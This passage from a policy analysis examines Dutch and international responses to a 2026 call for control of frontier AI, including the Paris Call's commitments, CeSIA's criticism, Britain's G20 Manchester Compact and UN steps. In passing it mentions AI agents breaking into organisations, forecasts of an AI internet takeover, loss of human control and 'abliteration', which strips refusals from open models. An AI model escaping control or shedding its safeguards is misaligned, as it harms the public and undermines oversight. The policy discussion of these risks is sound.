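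Working with France, Britain and Germany, as Jetten wants, could lower the cost. A joint institute would also avoid some of the competition for scarce specialists. But Britain's institute handles information that companies and intelligence services share in confidence, and it would have to decide how much of this Dutch staff could see. The Dutch would probably get further by offering a speciality than by asking to share in everything. One option is cybersecurity, for which they have an international reputation, according to the July strategy.

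Besides its EU partners, Aerdts wants the government to cooperate with "middle powers", and she named South Korea, Singapore, Japan and Canada. Canada and Singapore signed the call at its launch, and all four belong to the international network of AI institutes. In July the ministers had said the Netherlands would seek to join that network too, but it would have few testers to contribute without an institute of its own.

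On the day of the letter, the government also published *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), its reply to two reports from outside the government. Both urged the Netherlands and Europe to act immediately to stay in charge of their own future. One is a plan with specific recommendations, and the other is a scenario of what could happen if Europe's AI strategy lacks ambition. Nicolaï had asked who could stop a dangerous system, whereas their criticism was that Europe risked falling behind.

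### The demand for testing

The Netherlands can do little by itself to make companies test their models and admit independent evaluators, as the call demands. The European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the Act generally prevents member states from adding their own restrictions. A Dutch law requiring every frontier developer to pass an outside test before release could therefore conflict with EU law. The EU's own testing duties already apply in the Netherlands.

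The Dutch government could use its vote in Brussels to press for independent evaluation without the current exceptions, or for clearer rules on models that companies use only internally. Both would fit the ministers' promise in July to contribute to the further development and effective implementation of the AI Act.

The Dutch government also buys AI. The November letter includes plans for more joint purchasing of AI within government, mainly to share development costs. Ministries could use these contracts to require that an independent evaluator has examined any frontier model they buy. A developer that wanted the business would have to show who had tested the model and what access the testers had, though a contract would not give a Dutch official access to OpenAI's internal messages. Such a requirement would need no new treaty and probably no new law.

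The leaders' call also left out liability. On 9 November, *Motie van het lid Dassen over een juridisch kader voor de aansprakelijkheid* (Dassen, 2026) proposed a legal framework for damage caused by AI models. Brakel had criticised any attempt to shield companies from such claims. Unlike a testing rule, a liability rule would let a developer choose its own precautions but make it pay if they failed.

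### Standards, reports and the institution

The Netherlands can do more about the demand addressed to governments. It can join the network's tests, send people to standards committees and pay for an institute. The July strategy includes a training programme on AI standards for other countries and a network to connect governments with standards organisations. Both contribute modestly to the expertise that the leaders want to make available in every region, though writing standards takes different skills from testing frontier models.

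EU law already covers much of the incident reporting, at least on paper. The Netherlands could ask the Commission to share more of the reports with other member states and trusted countries outside the EU. To match the openness it asks of others, it could also tell its partners when an AI agent breaks into a Dutch organisation, without waiting for the developer to report it.

The international institution is still only a proposal, and the Netherlands can't create it by itself. The Dutch government was also still exploring compute governance when Jetten signed the call. But the country has some relevant assets. The Hague hosts the international organisation that inspects chemical weapons stocks, so Dutch officials have experience hosting inspectors whom rival powers have to trust. Dutch diplomats also launched an international process on responsible military AI in 2023 and introduced the first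 UN resolution on the subject a year later. ASML's sales records could help with a register of chip production, but so far the government describes the company mainly as an economic and diplomatic advantage.

Dutch policy therefore matches the call fairly well in direction but poorly in effort. The largest mismatch is in the demand that Dutch ministers could meet on their own. Jetten and the others wrote that governments should ensure access to expertise they can trust, but seven weeks later his government was still considering whether to have an institute. That pace is ordinary for a ministry but looks slow given the forecasts that prompted the call.

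### More capacity at home, more control abroad

The Dutch government wants more computing power, more European models and faster adoption of AI, while asking companies elsewhere to accept stricter control. An American official could fairly ask whether the Dutch would support control as strongly if the leading companies were based in the Netherlands.

The two aims are easier to combine than that question implies. Most of the Dutch plans concern using AI in five sectors: healthcare, energy, food, security and high tech. A program that helps a nurse with paperwork adds little to the race between frontier developers. To control frontier models, a government also needs chips to run them and engineers who understand them. Without either, it has to take a developer's word for what its models can do. The Groningen computing centre will serve public authorities as well as companies, so a future safety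 institute could use it for some tests.

The aims do conflict over access. In July the ministers wanted to secure the most advanced models for Europe, but a developer that faces strict tests may release its models there late or not at all. The ministers count on the EU's 450 million relatively prosperous consumers to make the market too valuable for developers to ignore, but every hospital that builds its work around an American model weakens Europe's position. Developing European alternatives would strengthen it, but only slowly.

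They conflict again in the choice of partners. The Netherlands has signed the call, but it has also joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. At the partnership's June summit, Helberg argued against restrictive AI rules. The government also wants "stable and predictable relations" with both the United States and China. This is sensible for a small trading country, but it means the Dutch would have a lot to lose if Washington started to treat support for international oversight as an unfriendly act. Signing the non-binding call does not show what they would do in that case.

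A European frontier model would test Dutch intentions. If the EU project that receives the €120 million ever helped to build one, the Netherlands could ask its partners to make independent evaluation a condition of the funding. A model it had helped to pay for would then have to meet the same demand it now makes of OpenAI and Anthropic. The government could argue for that condition before the money becomes available in 2027. If it waits until a European company is in the lead, jobs and national pride will be at stake, and the arguments for an exception will closely resemble those Trump uses now.

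### The charge of state control and censorship

The harshest Dutch reaction to the call came from the right-wing site Dagelijksestandaard.nl, which described it as a demand for state control of AI and a direct attack on freedom. Jetten had written on X that governments should steer AI guided by "democratic legitimacy and public values". The site argued that "public values" means the progressive opinions of the governing class, and that the real purpose is to suppress AI models that contradict the government on nitrogen pollution, climate policy or immigration. It compared the plan to a digital Ministry of Truth and accused Jetten of wanting to keep AI from citizens and independent developers.

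The text of the call gives little support for this. The leaders do want more state power over AI companies, so "state control" is a fair description of part of the call. But the tests they ask for concern safety and security risks, such as a model's ability to break into computers. None of their demands covers the opinions or facts a model may present, and they do not ask for a licence for each model. The claim that Jetten wants to keep AI from citizens and independent developers also fits badly with Dutch policy, because the ministers promised in July to encourage the development and use of open European language models, which anyone can run. A testing rule could still make it harder to publish the weights of a very capable model, so independent developers have reason to watch how legislators write it.

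The call's vagueness gives critics a better argument than Jetten's choice of words. The leaders define neither "safety" nor "control", and some of the signatory governments restrict what their citizens may say. A minister in such a country could require a chatbot to avoid criticising the government and call this a safety standard. The leaders' promise to follow international law offers some protection, because human rights treaties protect freedom of expression. However, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have not joined the main treaty on civil and political rights. A sentence limiting the common standards to severe dangers would have answered much of this objection with little downside.

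The Dutch government can still add such a limit at home. Disinformation is among the risks the safety institute might handle. An official who decides which of a model's statements count as disinformation comes much closer to the danger described on the site than one who tests whether the model can write a virus. When Britain renamed its institute in 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. If the Netherlands copies the British model, it could copy that restriction too. The Dutch institute could still study whether AI makes large propaganda campaigns cheaper, without ruling on whether a particular claim about nitrogen is true.

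## The Paris Call and other follow-up agreements

Three days after Aerdts sent her letter to parliament, the Netherlands signed a second international statement on frontier AI, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. Its signatories name the September call among the efforts that prepared the ground for it, along with the Security Council meeting and the Hiroshima and Seoul commitments. The Paris Call is longer and more detailed than the September call, and companies signed it too. (The Dutch government published it as the "Paris Declaration", but it is the same agreement.)

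### Who signed in Paris

Macron hosted the meeting at the Élysée Palace on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, a yearly conference on international cooperation. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported around fifty participants, including Altman, Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. France had moved quickly from not signing the September call at its launch to hosting this meeting. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* had mentioned France's absence from the call in its headline.

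France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed on 9 November. All six had backed the September call. Bahrain was missing from the list of 24 September, but its signature in Paris suggests that the omission was more likely a clerical error than a change of mind. The ten companies were Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists four research and campaign groups, including LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation.

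The list that the Dutch government published on 10 November has nine states, including three additions: Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements, which would explain the additions but not why the Dutch list has only nine companies and omits Sakana AI. Japan and the United Kingdom are the important additions because neither had signed the September call when it came out.

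The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Google's absence is more surprising than Meta's, because Google had signed the EU's Code of Practice and Meta had refused to. Most supporters of the September call are also absent. About 30 countries had endorsed that call by early November, and three of its original supporters, Germany, Kenya and Singapore, are on neither Paris list. They may still join, but so far fewer governments support the Paris text, which is more detailed than the September call.

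### The three commitments

Policymakers, researchers and developers first commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Common technical standards and testing methods would support it. The signatories want the framework to focus on misuse, especially for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and on the dangers of models that act more independently or pursue the wrong goals, up to and including loss of control. They give a supporting role to the international network of AI institutes, which could help make methods and results comparable across regions.

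They also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing protocols, risk assessments and stress test results. This is the most concrete promise in the Paris Call, since anyone can check whether the repository exists. The repository's value depends on who decides what is sensitive. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research, and a repository full of reports redacted in this way would be of limited use.

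The second commitment is about responsibility. The signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, throughout a model's life, with oversight by those authorities and independent evaluation. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. Developers take on several duties of their own:

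- They will disclose what their models can do, where they fall short and which risks are known.
- They will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".
- They will build in ways to shut down models that they control, including during training and internal use.
- They will work on clear internal governance, with adequate resources and independent oversight.

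Developers also acknowledge the risk of "abliteration", which means altering a published model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They want to address it without losing the benefits of open-weight models.

The third commitment covers information sharing and early warning. The signatories consider rapid alert systems essential and see value in a common way of classifying incidents. They want to share timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures of control over AI and "material precursor signals of serious harm". Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers, so that employees with reasonable grounds to report a systemic risk can do so without fear of legal or professional retaliation.

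### How the demands changed

| The September call | The Paris Call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory pre-deployment testing | Compliance with national safety standards throughout a model's life | Wider in time, but without a duty to test every model before use |
| Independent evaluation with "sufficient access" | Developers support it where appropriate | Weaker |
| Common standards | A common framework, a standard format and a public repository | More specific |
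| Shared reports of serious incidents | Common classification, precursor signals and protection for whistleblowers | More specific, though mostly as an aim |
| Trusted expertise in every region | Methods and results that more regions can use | Weaker |
| An institution to set standards, enable verification and convene states | Exploring whether a "cooperation mechanism" for incident information would help | Mostly dropped |
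| Capability thresholds | No equivalent | Dropped |

The wider timing is an improvement, since a rule that applied only at release would have missed the Hugging Face break-in. The Paris signatories explicitly mention training and internal use, which avoids disputes over whether "pre-deployment" covers a company's own use of a model.

The Paris Call's wording on outside evaluators is weaker than that of the September call, in which the leaders asked for sufficient access. It says developers will support evaluators in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company treat the access it already gives as enough. OpenAI announced its embedded assessors a week after the Paris Call. Under terms like Transluce's, which let OpenAI decide on any request for more access, the company could say that it was fully keeping its Paris promise.

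Precursor signals could prove the most useful addition. OpenAI's near miss in late May, which the company did not have to report under EU or Californian law, fits the Paris wording well. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing such information, so a company that withholds a near miss could say it has broken no promise.

All that remains of the proposed institution is a question about whether a mechanism for sharing information would help and what its scope could be. Verification nearly disappeared too. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas that need urgent results. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also list verification, but without any commitment. Canada probably posted a slightly earlier draft, which would mean that verification was added at the last moment.

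The Paris Call also leaves out the principle that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and the requirement to follow international law. It lists the loss of human control, which was the leaders' main worry in September, among the risks to evaluate.

### What changed when companies signed

No company signed the September call, in which governments told companies what to do. OpenAI and Anthropic made promises in their own names in Paris, which their employees and customers can cite against them. The shutdown promise, for example, is specific and covers internal use, and an outside evaluator could check it by asking for a demonstration.

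The promise would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI learned of the attack too late for a switch to prevent it. It also covers only models the developer controls, which excludes stolen or published copies.

The Paris Call's language was probably softened to get companies to sign. A government can demand mandatory testing without the companies' agreement, but a company asked to sign that demand will want to know what it must do. This would explain phrases such as "as appropriate". It may also explain why governments link clearer liability rules to legal certainty for AI companies. Clear rules could benefit people harmed by AI systems, but also companies that want to cap their liability. Brakel's warning about a liability shield applies here, although nothing in the Paris Call requires one.

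Even the promise of strict compliance adds little for now. The United States has no binding federal standard for testing frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic already have to obey California and EU law. The promise would matter more if national authorities recognised detailed standards that went beyond those laws, because the companies have already said they will follow such standards.

### The criticism from CeSIA

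CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, objected that the Paris Call lacks effective means of enforcement. Stanciuc, who reported the criticism, also notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk that no developer may exceed. Neither the French presidency nor the companies appear to have replied publicly.

CeSIA had already asked for much more before Paris. The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) by CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, published three days after the September call, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement. AI Safety Connect later endorsed the Paris Call, so two of the groups behind the statement ended up on different sides. An organisation can support a modest agreement and still want a stricter one, so AI Safety Connect's positions may be consistent.

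CeSIA is right about the text of the Paris Call, which sets no penalties or deadlines and puts no office in charge. Suppose two institutes tested a model, found that it could help design a new virus, and published their conclusion in the agreed format. The developer could release the model the next day without breaking any rule in the Paris Call, unless the authorities in its own country had forbidden it.

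Supporters could answer that governments need a common way to measure danger before they can agree on how much to allow. Governments made their promise in Seoul before they had common tests, and they didn't keep it, which supports measuring first. But that doesn't explain why the signatories set no date for returning to the limits.

### Britain and Norway

In October, Norway's government was collecting advice from researchers and others for a new strategy on AI and AI safety, and planned to use it to follow up the September call, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026). On 12 November, Micaelsen, the minister who had launched the call on Norwegian television, signed an agreement with Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan.

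Much of the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concerns computing infrastructure, defence and research. On security, the ministers want the UK's AI Security Institute and its partner, AI Norway, to share good practice in testing and evaluation and what they know about the abilities and risks of advanced systems. The two countries' cybersecurity authorities would take part. On governance, the ministers will look for ways British and Norwegian initiatives can reinforce cooperation in international forums.

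The ministers only "committed to explore" these areas. They state that the document creates no legal rights or obligations and that the work depends on available resources. Norway still stands to gain regular contact with an institute that tests frontier models before release, which few supporters of the September call have. This is a small, practical version of the access to expertise that the leaders wanted for every region, though other countries need it more than Norway does.

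The sentence about initiatives probably refers to Støre's call and Britain's own plan for a global agreement. The two could easily have competed for the same governments' attention. A single set of standards is also more likely if the countries writing the drafts talk to each other.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Burnham said at the UN General Assembly in September that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and work towards common global principles and standards that provide "transparency and access", as B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) reported in Danish. He wanted governments, rather than technology companies, to take the biggest decisions about AI, according to Koopman's *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026) reports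 that he presented Britain as an "honest broker".

In October, ministers in his own government were still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

The plan became more definite on 30 November, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. Self's *Burnham* (2026) reports that he warned of a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He asked countries to agree on the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The September call contains a very similar principle.

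Burnham relied on a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript by one of the MPs who questioned him, quotes the letter as saying there is evidence that companies are speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. The institute said that how far this would go was highly uncertain. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a harsher passage, in which the institute's leaders say they have no reliable evidence that current safety techniques can make more capable systems safe.

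The letter is credible because it comes from a government institute with no AI model to sell. Many of September's warnings came from people whose companies had one to sell. The institute still had to take some of its evidence from those companies, such as OpenAI's estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares.

The agreement Burnham wants is called the Manchester Compact, after the city that will host the G20 summit. It would have four principles, and EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, all of which have counterparts in the September call. The main difference is the forum, because the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Russia, as well as the EU and the African Union.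 An agreement there would reach the governments that the call did not.

Those governments are also the main obstacle. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a tight timetable. Burnham admitted that a regime acceptable to both Washington and Beijing would not be easy to build, according to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian state agency's report based on The Economist.

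G20 leaders normally adopt declarations by consensus, so Trump could insist on removing anything that looks like international oversight. The others could go ahead without him, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when they adopted a declaration while the United States boycotted the summit. But a compact without the United States would have the same gap as the September call. Burnham may have to choose between a weak text that Washington accepts and a stronger one that does not bind the country where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

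Burnham's government also wants the international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids a British rule that other countries later contradict. But Burnham will be asking those countries to accept safety checks that British law doesn't yet require. A working law would give his negotiators an example to point to.

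He has some support in Europe. On 1 December BriefTea's *EU ministers demand global AI safety pact after Anthropic warning*, another summary of a Politico story, reported that EU ministers had called for a global pact and thought Europe should lead the effort. Time may be a bigger problem, because the Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, about two months after the latest date in Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover.

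### No new institution at the UN

By early December 2026, there was no sign that UN member states had taken a formal step towards the institution proposed in the September call, or had begun a process to explore one. The closest development was Guterres's appeal on 23 November for a risk-management framework within a year.

He was speaking in Bridgetown, Barbados, at the end of a special summit on AI safety. He also asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another, Xinhua reported. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, probably a reference to the September call. The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action, focuses on investment in the Global South. Participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that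 would give countries basic computing power. Such a pool could help a shared African institute run its own tests. The access to expertise promised in the September call would not be enough for that by itself.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and on ways to evaluate and verify their risks. He wanted them to do this through the UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue, according to Xinhua. That fits the leaders' wish to build on existing mechanisms, but only member states can strengthen the two bodies' powers. Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to press member states for most of the year he allowed.

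The General Assembly could pass a resolution on the institution at any time. The next scheduled UN meeting on AI governance open to every government is the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.
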